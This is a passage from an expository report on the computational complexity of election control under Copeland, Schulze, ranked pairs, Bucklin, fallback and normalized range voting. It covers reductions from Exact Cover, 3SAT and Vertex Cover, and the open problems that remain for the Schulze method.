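In the example, c's loss to d contributes −1. Candidate e contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because c beats e and d ties with e. Candidate f contributes 1 − 0 = 1, because c beats f and d loses to f. The total is 0.5.

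Deleting f therefore puts d ahead of c, and d wins with 1.5 points to c's 1. Deleting e instead leaves c, d and f tied on one point each, which is enough to stop c from winning in the unique-winner model.

Candidate f contributes the same amount whether or not e is running, so the chair can plan both deletions and additions as under Borda. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that this works for every α. Without f on the ballot, d would win, and a chair who wanted to stop d could add f. This gives c one more point and d none, so c wins.

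Partitioning the candidates is also easy. In the example, the chair can hold a preliminary round between c and d, which eliminates c. Candidate f then wins the final against d and e with 1.5 points.

In the unique-winner model, some partition keeps c from being the only winner exactly when c is not the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner is the only winner of every round. If c is not the Condorcet winner, some rival beats or ties with c. A rival who beats c can eliminate c in a preliminary round between the two. A rival who ties with c can do the same under TE.

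Under TP, c survives a tied round, so if nobody beats c the chair needs another plan. Suppose α is less than 1, and consider the rivals who tie with c:

- If one of them, d, beats another, e, the chair holds a preliminary round between c, d and e. Candidate d scores 1 + α and c only 2α, so c is out.
- If they all tie with one another, the chair puts c in a round with the candidates c beats. Candidate c wins that round but then meets only the tied rivals in the final, where everyone shares first place.

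Under Llull voting, α = 1, so 1 + α equals 2α and the first plan fails, but a different split works. Under Borda, the corresponding problem in the ties-promote (TP) model is NP-complete.

In the nonunique-winner model, the same test works under TE. Under TP, the chair needs a set of candidates in which some rival outscores c, and the method for deleting candidates finds such a set if one exists.

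### Electing a particular candidate

Faliszewski and colleagues used reductions from Vertex Cover to prove that it is hard to make a chosen candidate p win by changing the candidates. Vertex Cover is Hitting Set restricted to subsets with two members. If the members are drawn as dots (vertices) and the pairs as lines joining them (edges), the problem is to decide whether some k vertices touch every edge.

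These proofs only need to specify who beats whom, because votes can produce any pattern of wins, losses and ties. Adding two voters can make *a* beat *b* without affecting any other contest. One ranks *a* first, *b* second and then everyone else, and the other ranks everyone else in the reverse order, followed by *a* and *b*. Their other preferences cancel out.

For deleting candidates, the election has one candidate for each vertex and one for each edge. Each edge candidate starts with the same score as p and beats the two vertex candidates at its ends, while p loses to every vertex candidate. Deleting a vertex candidate lowers the score of each adjoining edge candidate by one point and leaves p's score unchanged. To put p ahead of all the edge candidates with k deletions, the chair must find k vertices that together touch every edge. Deleting an edge candidate is never better than deleting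 a vertex candidate at one of its ends.

The proof for adding an unlimited number of candidates shows why α matters. The edge candidates are on the ballot from the start, along with p and another rival r, and the vertices are spoilers. Every spoiler ties with p, loses to r, beats the candidates for its own edges and ties with the other edge candidates. With α = 0.5, the effects are:

| | Before any spoiler enters | Effect of each added spoiler |
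|---|---|---|
| p's lead over an edge candidate | 0 | +0.5 if the spoiler's vertex is on that edge, otherwise 0 |
| p's lead over r | (k + 1)/2 | −0.5 |

The chair must add a vertex from every edge, but after k + 1 additions r's score reaches p's. To keep p ahead of r, the chair can therefore add at most k vertices, even though the problem itself sets no limit.

This construction relies on a tie being worth something, but less than a win. If α is 0 or 1, every spoiler gives p either nothing or a full point. The chair can ignore the spoilers who give p nothing and add all the rest. No rival gains more than p from any of them, so they can hurt p only by scoring too many points themselves. The chair removes any spoiler who scores at least as many points as p, recalculates the scores, and repeats. If p is not the only winner at the end, no set of spoilers would have worked. With a limit on the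 number of spoilers, the chair can't simply add them all, and the problem is NP-hard for every α.

Faliszewski and colleagues proved in *Llull and Copeland Voting Broadly Resist Bribery and Control* (2007) that Copeland voting with α = 0 or α = 1 resists all but one of the standard types of constructive control. They introduced the general α in *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2007) and found that Copeland voting resists all the standard types when α is strictly between 0 and 1.

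### Why deleting voters is hard

The method for deleting voters under Borda doesn't work under Copeland, because a voter's effect on c's lead is not fixed. In the six-voter election, consider the two voters who rank c first:

| Voters deleted | c's score | d's score | c's lead over d |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| c, e, f, d | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c, f, d, e | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 2 | −1 |

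Deleting the second voter alone increases c's lead over d, because e then beats d instead of tying. Deleting both voters makes d the winner. Each deletion changes the margin in all six contests by one vote, but a score changes only when a contest becomes a tie or stops being one. Whether that happens depends on which other voters the chair deletes.

Faliszewski and colleagues use this to prove NP-hardness by a reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets. The instance used for approval voting serves as an example here too. It has nine elements b1 to b9, a target of k = 3 sets, and the four sets {b1, b2, b3}, {b4, b5, b6}, {b7, b8, b9} and {b1, b4, b7}. The candidates are c, one serious rival p, and the nine elements. The chair may delete three voters and, in this version, wants c not to be among the winners.

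| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | all nine elements, p, c |
| 3 | p, c, all nine elements |
| 1 for each set | c, the six elements outside the set, p, the three in the set |
| 1 for each set | c, the three elements in the set, p, the six outside it |

Candidate c starts with ten points, beating p 8–6 and each element 11–3. Candidate p ties 7–7 with every element.

Only p can overtake c. Three deletions cannot stop c from beating all nine elements, so c keeps at least nine points. Each element loses to c, so it has at most nine points. To get more points than c, p must beat c and not lose to any element.

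Candidate p beats c only if all three deleted voters prefer c to p, which makes the result 6–5. The chair must therefore choose all three from the eight voters attached to the sets.

These deletions also affect the contests between p and the elements. For example, if two of the three deleted voters rank p above b4, p keeps five supporters against b4's six and loses that contest. So for each element, at most one deleted voter may rank p above it.

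There are nine elements. A voter from the third row of the table ranks p above three of them, and a voter from the fourth row ranks p above six. If the chair deletes a voter from the fourth row, the three deleted voters rank p above at least 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 elements in total, so some element is counted twice. All three must therefore come from the third row, and their sets must not overlap, so together they cover all nine elements exactly once.

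Conversely, if the chair deletes the third-row voters for the first three sets, p beats every other candidate by six votes to five. If the chair deletes the voter for {b1, b4, b7} instead of the one for {b1, b2, b3}, p loses to b4 and b7, and c wins by nine points to eight.

For n sets and 3k elements, the first two rows contain n − 1 and n − k + 2 voters, and the argument is the same for any k greater than 2. The argument works for every α and also covers the constructive problem, since p can be made the only winner whenever c can be stopped.

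Deleting any two voters who prefer c to p would stop c from winning this election under Condorcet voting, but under Copeland c would still have at least nine points and win. To make c lose under Copeland, the chair has to put a rival above c, and the rival's score depends on its contests with all the other candidates.

In the unique-winner model, the chair could succeed in the same election by raising p's score to nine points, which might not require an exact cover. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore change the votes so that p can at best tie c head to head. To tie c overall, p must then score as many points against the other candidates as c does, which again requires an exact cover.

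### Adding and splitting voters

When the chair adds voters, a few new ballots can reverse many contests. Suppose there are 15 elements and the chair may add five voters. Candidate c starts 16 points ahead of p, but c beats each element by only two votes, and p loses to another candidate, s, by only four. All other margins are too large for five voters to overturn.

The pool contains one voter for each set. That voter ranks p first, then the twelve elements outside the set, then c, then the three elements in the set, and then everyone else. If the chair adds five voters whose sets form an exact cover, four of them rank each element above c and one ranks it below. Candidate c then loses to all 15 elements by one vote and drops 15 points. Candidate p gains a point by overtaking s, so p and c tie for first.

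If two of the five sets share an element, that element gains only three votes against c and loses two, so c still beats it by one vote and remains the only winner. The proof also works for the nonunique-winner model if p starts one point higher.

For partition of voters under TP, the proof extends the 14-voter election by adding a candidate, s, and four voters. The 14 original voters all rank s last, while the new voters rank s first, c second, then the elements, and p last. Among all 18 voters, c is the Condorcet winner, so the chair has to eliminate c in both groups.

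Twelve of the 18 voters rank c above p and all the elements, so these voters are a majority in at least one group. Only s can keep c from winning that group. Since only the four new voters support s, the group can contain at most three of the old voters. Moving these old voters there affects the other group in the same way as deleting them, and c loses the other group only if their sets form an exact cover. The proofs for TE use variants of this election.

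### What full resistance covers

Researchers proved that Copeland voting with α strictly between 0 and 1 is resistant to every standard type of constructive control, meaning that a chair who wants to elect a particular candidate faces an NP-hard problem whichever standard action they use. After a 15-year search, it was the first natural rule with quickly computable winners shown to have this property.

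This does not protect c from a chair who would accept any other winner. For every α, Copeland voting is vulnerable to the seven of the eleven forms of destructive control that change or partition the candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues call this "somewhat disappointing". The title of their 2008 technical report included "Bribery and Control", which they changed to "Bribery and Constructive Control" for the journal.

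According to *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025), deleting candidates to make a chosen one win is NP-complete under Copeland even with only six voters. But deleting candidates to stop someone from winning is easy with any number of voters.

A destructive chair who can influence only turnout or the grouping of voters faces an NP-hard problem, although it becomes tractable when there are few candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that people should choose a voting rule based partly on the attacks they expect. By that standard, Copeland is better suited to elections in which somebody other than the chair fixes the list of candidates and all of them stand in a single round. If the chair can recruit candidates, persuade them to withdraw or send some to a preliminary round, Copeland offers little computational protection.

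## Schulze and ranked pairs voting

The Schulze method and ranked pairs elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, as Copeland voting does. If there is none, they consider the size of each majority, whereas Copeland voting only counts wins and ties. Both rules resist most of the attacks that researchers have classified, but it is still unclear how hard it is to stop a Schulze winner by adding or deleting candidates.

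The question has some practical importance because organisations use the Schulze method. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues, 2026) lists the Pirate Parties of Sweden and Australia, the Wikimedia Foundation and the software project Kubernetes as users. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (Menton and Singh, 2012) reports that MTV used it to rank music videos. Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, is used much less often.

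Both rules protect against one kind of spoiler. If every voter ranks two similar candidates next to each other, having both on the ballot instead of just one does not change whether one of them wins.

### How the rules choose a winner

The Schulze method uses a graph in which each candidate is a point and an arrow runs from x to y if x beats y head to head. Each arrow is labeled with the pairwise margin. A path is a chain of arrows, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. Candidate x *defeats* y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x, where a missing path has strength zero. The winners are the candidates whom nobody defeats.

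*Control in Computational Social Choice* illustrates this with the association election mentioned at the start of the report. Anna, Belle, Chris and David are running for president. At first 12 members vote, and then a chair who wants David to win alone registers six more:

| Head-to-head result | Margin with 12 voters | Margin with 18 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Belle beats Anna | 2 | 4 |
| Belle beats Chris | 2 | 4 |
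| David beats Belle | 2 | 4 |
| Chris beats Anna | 2 | 2 |
| Anna beats David | 2 | 2 |
| David beats Chris | 2 | 2 |

With 12 voters, every candidate has a path of strength 2 to every other, so all four tie. With 18 voters, David has a path of strength 4 to each rival, directly to Belle and through Belle to Anna and Chris. Anna beats David head to head by only two votes, and every path back to David ends with that win, so none is stronger than 2. David is therefore the only winner.

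A new chair who wants to end David's sole victory can delete Belle. David's strong paths to Anna and Chris both ran through her. Without her, the three remaining candidates beat one another in a circle by two votes each, so they tie. Deleting Anna or Chris instead would leave David as the only winner. In the nonunique-winner model, the chair has to delete both Belle and Chris, so that Anna beats David by two votes.

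Ranked pairs sorts the head-to-head results by margin, largest first. It then accepts each result in order, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the candidate with no defeats among the accepted results.

In the Oakland school board election described earlier, ranked pairs would first accept Resnick's win over Manigo (557 votes) and then Hutchinson's win over Resnick (299). It would skip Manigo's win over Hutchinson (46), which would complete the circle, so Hutchinson would win. The Schulze method gives the same winner, because Hutchinson's path to Manigo has strength 299 and Manigo's path back has strength 46. If Resnick had withdrawn and the voters had kept the same preferences, Manigo would have won under either rule. A chair could therefore have made Hutchinson lose by removing Resnick, whom Hutchinson beat.

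The order in which ranked pairs considers equal margins can change the winner. If a candidate wins whenever some order elects them, deciding whether a given candidate wins is NP-complete. Researchers who study control therefore usually fix the order in advance. The winner is then quick to compute and unique, so the two winner models coincide.

### The results for a destructive chair

Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues collect the known results for adding and deleting candidates or voters in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024). They credit all the results for voters, and the ranked pairs results for candidates, to a 2012 paper by David Parkes and Lirong Xia. The results for partitions come from Menton and Singh, who use the nonunique-winner model.

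| Action | Schulze | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | resistant | resistant |
| Deleting voters | resistant | resistant |
| Partition of voters, TE or TP | resistant | open |
| Adding candidates, with a limit | open | resistant |
| Deleting candidates | unsettled (see below) | resistant |
| Partition or run-off partition of candidates, TE or TP | vulnerable | vulnerable |

A constructive chair faces an NP-hard problem under the Schulze method whichever standard action they use. Under ranked pairs, the same is true of adding and deleting voters or candidates. (Attacks on both rules become tractable when there are few candidates, as Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton showed in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*.)

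As under Copeland voting, partitioning the candidates is easy for a destructive chair because the chair only has to look for a rival who beats c head to head (or, under TE, ties with c). In the 18-voter election, Anna can eliminate David in a preliminary round, and Belle then wins the final against Anna and Chris.

### Why adding voters is hard

Under Borda, each new voter changes c's lead over a rival by a fixed amount, but the Schulze result depends on the weakest link in each path, and a new voter changes every margin at once. Maushagen and colleagues use this in a proof about a chair who replaces voters. A simplified version of their election shows why adding voters is hard.

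Take the same covering problem as for approval and Copeland voting, with elements b1 to b9, the four sets {b1, b2, b3}, {b4, b5, b6}, {b7, b8, b9} and {b1, b4, b7}, and a limit of three. The candidates are c, one serious rival d, and the nine elements. The margins are as follows:

| Head-to-head result | Margin |
|---|---|
| c beats each element | 100 |
| each element beats d | 24 |
| d beats c | 20 |

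The elements tie with one another. Candidate c has a path of strength 24 to d through any element, while d's path back has strength 20, so c is the only winner.

The pool has one voter for each set, who ranks the three elements in the set first, then d, then the other six elements, and c last. If the chair adds three of these voters, d's margin over c rises to 23. The effect on an element's margin over d depends on how many of the three chosen sets contain that element:

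| Chosen sets containing the element | Its margin over d |
|---|---|
| none | 21 |
| one | 23 |
| two | 25 |

The first three sets contain each element exactly once. Adding their voters brings every element's margin over d down to 23, so c and d have equally strong paths to each other, and c no longer wins alone. If the chair adds the voter for {b1, b4, b7} instead of the one for {b1, b2, b3}, then b4 and b7 each beat d by 25. Candidate c then has a path to d through either of them that is stronger than d's path back.

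The chair needs at least three voters. With two, for example, d beats c by only 22, while any element in exactly one of the two sets still beats d by 24. The chair must therefore find an exact cover.

The same election works for ranked pairs if the fixed order breaks ties in d's favour. If there is an exact cover, the rule accepts d's win over c before any element's win over d, and d wins the election. If there is no exact cover, some element beats d by more than d beats c, so the rule accepts that element's win first and then skips d's win over c.

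### Deleting candidates as a cutting problem

Deleting a candidate removes every path through that candidate and leaves the other paths unchanged. Deletion can therefore weaken the strongest path between two remaining candidates but never strengthen it. To make a rival d defeat c, the chair has to break c's strong paths to d while keeping a path from d to c that is stronger than any left from c to d.

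Under ranked pairs, if the chair deletes a candidate, the rule may accept a pairwise result that it previously skipped, and may then have to skip others that it previously accepted.

Under the Schulze method, the first half of the chair's task is the well-known problem of finding the fewest points whose removal cuts every path from one point to another. Fast algorithms solve this problem, but the smallest cut may also destroy the path that d needs.

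For example, suppose that c beats f1 and f2, who both beat e. Candidate e beats g1 and g2, who both beat d. Candidate d beats e, and e beats c. All these margins are two votes and all other contests are ties, so every candidate has a path to every other and all seven tie for first place. Deleting e would cut every path from c to d, but also d's only path to c, so c would still be among the winners. To make d defeat c, the chair has to delete two candidates, either f1 and f2 or g1 and g2.

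Menton and Singh called this problem path-preserving vertex cut. In the first version of their paper (2012), they claimed that destructive control by deleting candidates and by adding candidates could both be solved in polynomial time. They removed both claims from later versions and described the two problems as open. Their final table lists the Schulze method only as susceptible to these attacks.

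Cutting one path in a network can change from an easy problem to a hard one when another path must be kept. In *Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut*, Duan (2026) studied a network with three marked points, where the task is to remove a minimum set of connections so that the first point can still reach the second but not the third. Duan proved that this is NP-hard, even when the network has no cycles and can be drawn without crossings. The proof does not carry over directly to a Schulze chair, who removes candidates instead of connections and may choose any rival.

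### The 2024 algorithm

In 2024, Maushagen and colleagues revived the claim about deleting candidates, for the nonunique-winner model. They argued that if some plan makes c lose, then an equally small plan does so by deleting only candidates who directly beat a single rival. The chair can therefore choose a rival and limit the search to those candidates.

Their algorithm goes through the rivals one at a time. It skips a rival d if d has no path to c, or if c beats d directly by more than the strength of d's best path to c. Otherwise, it deletes everyone who beats d directly and lies on a path from c to d that the chair needs to break. If c still wins, it repeats this step until c loses or it reaches the limit. If it reaches the limit first, it tries the next rival. In the 18-voter election, Belle and Chris are the candidates who beat Anna directly, and deleting both makes David lose.

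The algorithm does not always find a successful plan, however. Consider an election with eight candidates, c, x, y and q1 to q5, in which the chair may delete two:

| Candidate | Beats by four votes | Beats by two votes |
|---|---|---|
| c | x, y | nobody |
| x | q1, q2 | nobody |
| y | q3, q4, q5 | nobody |
| q1 | q2, q3 | c |
| q2 | q3, q4 | c |
| q3 | q4, q5 | c |
| q4 | q5, q1 | c |
| q5 | q1, q2 | c |

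All other contests are ties. Candidate c has a path of strength 4 to every other candidate, and no path back to c is stronger than 2, so c is the only winner. If the chair deletes x and y, c loses to all five remaining candidates and has no path to any of them.

The algorithm misses this plan. Three candidates, x, q4 and q5, beat q1 directly, and all three lie on strong paths from c. Deleting all three would exceed the limit of two, so the algorithm moves on. The same happens with q2, q3, q4 and q5, each of whom also loses directly to three candidates. The algorithm skips x and y because c beats them directly by four votes. It therefore reports that two deletions cannot stop c.

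Deleting only two of a rival's three direct opponents also fails, because c can still reach that rival through the third. So the smallest successful plan in this election does not consist of one rival's direct opponents, which contradicts the argument behind the algorithm.

An ordinary cutting algorithm would find x and y here. Since q1 beats c directly, q1's path to c has no intermediate candidates, and no deletion can break it. The chair can deal with every such rival quickly. The unresolved case is a rival whose strong paths to c all run through other candidates, like d in the seven-candidate example. The problem may still be solvable in polynomial time, but the published proof does not show this. *Control in Computational Social Choice* lists the Schulze method as vulnerable to destructive control by deleting candidates, based on the 2024 result.

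Maushagen and colleagues left the unique-winner model open. They give an election in which deleting two candidates lets a rival tie with c for first place, although neither deleted candidate beats that rival directly. In that election, no two deletions make c lose outright.

### The repaired proof for a constructive chair

The 2024 paper also corrected Menton and Singh's proof that deleting candidates to make a chosen candidate p win is NP-complete. The proof reduces from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses with three literals each, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal.

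For a formula with k clauses, the chair may delete k candidates. Each clause has k + 1 identical clause candidates, too many to delete, and one candidate for each of its three literals. The clause candidates beat the first literal candidate, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats p. To protect p, the chair must break each clause's chain by deleting one of its literal candidates, which represents setting that literal to true.

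To stop the chair from making both a variable and its negation true, Menton and Singh gave each contradictory pair of literals k + 1 "negation candidates", who beat p and lose to both literals. Candidate p can reach these opponents only through one of the two literals, so the chair must keep at least one of them.

In the original election all the margins were two votes, which left a second route from the clauses to p. Maushagen and colleagues give a counterexample with two clauses:

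(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z).

Setting x and y to true satisfies the formula. If the chair follows this assignment and deletes x from the first clause and y from the second, the candidates for the second clause still beat "not x", who beats the negation candidates for x, who beat p. No other two deletions make p win either, so the reduction turns a satisfiable formula into an election the chair cannot control.

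To repair the proof, Maushagen and colleagues raised the margins along the clause chains to four and left the routes through the negation candidates at strength two. They also gave p a path of strength two to every clause candidate. These paths match the strength of any remaining route through the negation candidates, so the chair only has to break the chains. Menton checked the new construction and told them in December 2023 that it looked good to him. Maushagen and colleagues then adjusted the margins to prove the result in the unique-winner model too.

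### Adding candidates and the other open cases

A spoiler can create new paths both for c and for a rival, so adding more candidates may undo a successful attack. In the 18-voter association election, David beats Chris by two votes when only those two are on the ballot. Adding Anna produces a three-way tie, which stops David from winning alone, but adding Belle as well makes David the only winner again.

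This attack is also a cutting problem. The chair can treat every spoiler as already on the ballot and choose which to remove, keeping all the original candidates. If additions are limited, the chair must remove enough spoilers to meet the limit. Otherwise, the chair may remove any number, and the attack succeeds exactly when some choice of removals cuts c's strong paths to a rival and preserves the rival's path to c.

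Nobody has found a fast algorithm or a hardness proof for either version. *Control in Computational Social Choice* lists the two cases as its first challenge for future research. Maushagen and colleagues also leave open whether it is hard to make a Schulze winner lose by replacing candidates, where the chair must add one candidate from the pool for each one deleted. They proved that this attack is NP-complete under ranked pairs. Most of the open problems for ranked pairs concern partitions.

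More recent work on these rules has mostly turned to other questions. Chavrimootoo and colleagues studied which types of control coincide under the two rules, rather than how hard each type is. Cechlárová and colleagues studied elections in which each party nominates exactly one of its members. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the other parties can choose nominees who prevent a given candidate from being a Schulze winner, even with only three voters and at most three members in each party. With two voters, the problem can be solved in linear time.

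The hardness proof for choosing nominees does not settle the open cases. Choosing nominees and adding spoilers both determine who runs against c, but a party must nominate exactly one candidate, while a chair who adds spoilers may choose any combination within the limit.

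## Rules that resist most or all types of control

Every rule discussed so far leaves a destructive chair at least one easy attack. Plurality resists every attack on the list of candidates, but most attacks on its voters are easy to plan. Copeland voting has the opposite strengths. Theorems such as Arrow's and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's show that no voting rule can combine certain good properties, so one might suspect that no rule with quickly computable winners resists every attack. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008), in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, proved otherwise. They built a rule that is resistant to all twenty types of control that were standard at the time, ten for each goal. (The version of adding candidates with a limit came later, and their method covers it too.)

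Researchers aimed for resistance because no useful rule can be completely immune. Suppose a rule's result does not depend on candidates' names, and c is the only winner of some election. Copy that election with new names, so that d, the copy of c, is the only winner. Then merge the two elections by having each voter rank the original candidates as before and the copies below them, in the same order. Candidates c and d cannot both be the only winner of the merged election. If c is not, adding the copies has stopped c from winning alone, and if d is not, adding the originals has stopped d. Such a rule can therefore be immune to destructive control by adding candidates only if it never elects a sole winner.

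### Choosing the rule by the candidates' names

The construction combines several voting rules into one and uses the candidates' names to decide which of them applies. A computer stores a name as a string of symbols, and listing all possible strings in a fixed order gives each name a number. With three rules, the hybrid divides every candidate's number by three and looks at the remainders:

| Candidates' numbers | Rule that decides the election |
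|---|---|
| all divisible by 3, such as 3, 6 and 12 | plurality |
| all with remainder 1, such as 4, 7 and 10 | Condorcet |
| all with remainder 2, such as 2, 5 and 11 | a purpose-built rule, described below |
| a mixture | the purpose-built rule |

Any attack that is hard under one of the three rules is also hard under the hybrid. For example, stopping c required a hitting set in the 43-voter plurality election with candidates c, w, b1, b2 and b3. These candidates can be numbered 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 without affecting who wins, because plurality ignores names. Whichever candidates or voters the chair adds, deletes or partitions, every candidate in every round has a number divisible by three, so the hybrid uses plurality in every round. The chair can therefore stop c under the hybrid exactly when the chair can stop c under plurality, and a fast algorithm for controlling the hybrid would also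 work for plurality.

For a Condorcet election, the argument is the same, except that the numbers are multiplied by three and increased by one. The problem is still NP-hard even though an attack may be easy under the other two rules, because an NP-hard problem can have many easy instances.

The hybrid checks every name because, if it used only the alphabetically first one, the chair could switch to another rule by deleting that candidate.

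### A rule built for three attacks

Plurality and Condorcet voting between them resist all ten constructive types, but three destructive types are easy under both:

| Type of control | Constructive resistance from | Destructive resistance from |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, deleting or partitioning candidates | plurality | plurality |
| Partition of voters, TP | plurality | plurality |
| Partition of voters, TE | Condorcet | purpose-built rule |
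| Adding or deleting voters | Condorcet | purpose-built rule |

Hemaspaandra and colleagues had shown in *Anyone but Him* that approval voting is vulnerable to the same three attacks, so they invented a rule for the hybrid. Each voter gives one point to each of their top four candidates. A candidate wins if more than half of the voters rank them first, unless every other candidate has exactly one point.

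The exception turns the chair's task into an exact cover problem. Take the elements b1 to b6 and the three sets from the Condorcet example, with one voter for each set:

| Voter | Top four candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, b1, b2, b3 |
| 2 | c, b4, b5, b6 |
| 3 | c, b1, b2, b4 |

All three voters rank c first, and b1, b2 and b4 have two points each, so c wins. If the chair deletes voter 3, each of the six elements has exactly one point, and nobody wins. Deleting voter 1 or voter 2 instead leaves some element without a point, so c still wins. In general, the remaining voters must form an exact cover for c to lose.

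For adding voters, the election starts with one registered voter, who ranks c first, followed by three extra candidates x, y and z. The voters for the sets are in the pool, and the chair must again add an exact cover. For splitting the voters, the proof also adds one voter for each set who ranks x first. The chair puts the original registered voter and an exact cover in one group, where c falls under the exception. In the other group, x's supporters keep c from having a majority. (This proof needs a candidate who stands alone in the final to win, so the exception must not apply when there are no other candidates.)

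This hybrid is impractical for real elections. A candidate could change the winner by registering under a different name, and the purpose-built rule can reject a unanimous favourite because of how the other points are distributed. A referee also objected that the candidates' remainders will usually differ, so the last rule decides almost every election. With five candidates and random numbers, the remainders all agree in only about one election in 81.

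Hemaspaandra and colleagues reply that they did not design the hybrid for practical use. They wanted to rule out a theorem that no rule with quickly computable winners can resist all twenty types, and one example does that, however strange it is. The purpose-built rule later became unnecessary. Llull voting resists every attack on voters for both goals, so a hybrid of plurality and Llull voting resists all the standard types and always elects somebody. This hybrid still depends on names, however, and its existence does not show that a rule people might use can do as well.

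### Bucklin and fallback voting

Bucklin voting starts by counting first choices. If no candidate is the first choice of more than half of the voters, it counts first and second choices together, then the top three, and so on. Counting stops as soon as at least one candidate has a majority, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The method is named after James W. Bucklin, and Grand Junction, Colorado, used it from 1909 to 1922.

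Here is an election with six voters, adapted from *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |
| 1 | d, c, a, b |

A majority is four votes, and c has only three first choices. Counting the top two places, c has four votes, a and d have three each, and b has two, so c wins. If the chair deletes b, a moves from third to second place on two ballots. Candidate a then has five votes to c's four and wins. Deleting a weak candidate can therefore move others up on many ballots and change the winner.

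Under fallback voting, which Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver proposed, voters rank only the candidates they approve. The count proceeds as in Bucklin voting, but if no one has a majority after all the approved candidates are counted, the candidate with the most approvals wins. Many American cities that adopted "Bucklin voting" between 1910 and 1917 in fact used this rule.

A Bucklin election is a fallback election in which every voter approves of every candidate. *Bucklin Voting is Broadly Resistant to Control* (2010) points out that any attack that is hard under Bucklin is therefore also hard under fallback voting.

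Fallback voting resists 20 of the 22 types of control, including all eleven constructive types. The two exceptions are destructive control by adding voters and by deleting voters. Bucklin voting has the same two weaknesses and has been proven to resist 19 types. For the remaining type, destructive control by partition of voters under TP, *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* shows only that the attack sometimes works under Bucklin, not how hard it is.

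The two easy attacks can be planned by considering one rival a and one stage of the count at a time. Suppose the chair wants a to catch c when voters' top i places count. This works if three conditions hold:

- Candidate a has a majority from the top i places.
- Candidate c does not have a majority from the top i − 1 places.
- Candidate a has at least as many votes as c from the top i places.

Then either another candidate has won at an earlier stage, or c is not the only winner at stage i. To check the conditions, the chair only needs to know whether each voter ranks a in the top i places and whether they rank c above, at or below place i. This gives six types of voter. With v voters to choose from, there are at most (v + 1)⁶ ways to decide how many of each type to add or delete, which is polynomial in v. Fallback voting needs one more test, for elections decided by approvals.

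In the six-voter election, deleting one voter who ranks c first is enough. Three votes are now a majority, and c and d are each ranked in the top two by exactly three voters, so they tie.

Attacks on candidates do not simplify in this way, because each deletion can change the remaining candidates' positions differently on different ballots. Destructive control by deleting candidates is W[2]-hard for both rules when the parameter is the number of deletions. The constructive version is also W[2]-hard under Borda with the same parameter.

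*Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* describes the search for a broadly resistant natural voting rule as "essentially completed", partly because the remaining gaps involve destructive control, which it says seems less important. That reason is weak for anyone worried about a chair who wants to block a candidate. The two gaps correspond to turnout drives and voter suppression, which are among the most familiar forms of election control.

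### Normalized range voting

Range voting lets each voter score every candidate on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins. Approval voting is the special case where the only scores are 0 and 1, and the two rules have the same results for every type of control. Menton (2010) found in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* that normalizing each voter's scores makes range voting much more resistant.

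Normalized range voting stretches each ballot so that the voter's favourite among the candidates who are running gets the highest possible score and their least favourite gets zero. If the scale runs from 0 to r and a voter's scores range from l to h, a score of s becomes

r(s − l)/(h − l).

A ballot that gives everyone the same score does not count. In the following example from Menton, with the candidates renamed, the scale runs from 0 to 2:

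| Number of voters | Score for c | Score for b | Score for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Candidate c wins with 14 points, against 12 for b and 8 for d. If the chair deletes d, the last four voters have b as their favourite, and the rule raises their score for b from 1 to 2. Candidate b now has 16 points and wins. Under ordinary range voting, b would still have 12 points and lose.

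Adding or deleting voters does not change who is running, so each ballot contributes a fixed amount to c's lead over a rival, and the method used for Borda works here too. These are again the only two easy types:

| Destructive action | Bucklin | Fallback | Normalized range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Deleting voters | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
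| Partition of voters, TE | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Partition of voters, TP | open | resistant | resistant |
| Adding, deleting or partitioning candidates | resistant | resistant | resistant |

Partition of voters is hard because the rule stretches the ballots again when only the finalists remain. The proof for TE uses this to bring back a candidate who scored poorly in the full field. Take the covering problem with elements b1 to b9 and the sets {b1, b2, b3}, {b4, b5, b6}, {b7, b8, b9} and {b1, b4, b7}. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and a compromise candidate d joins c and the nine elements:

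| Number of voters | Candidates with a score of 4 | Other scores above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each set | the six elements outside the set | 2 for d |
| 8 | all nine elements | 2 for d |
| 2 | c | 2 for d |
| 1 for each element | that element | 1 for d and for each other element |
| 19 | c | none |

Candidate c wins easily with 84 points. No element has more than 56, and d has only 37. But exactly half of the 42 voters prefer d to c, so the two would tie in a final with 84 points each. Any element would lose a final to c, so the chair can stop c only by getting d through the first round.

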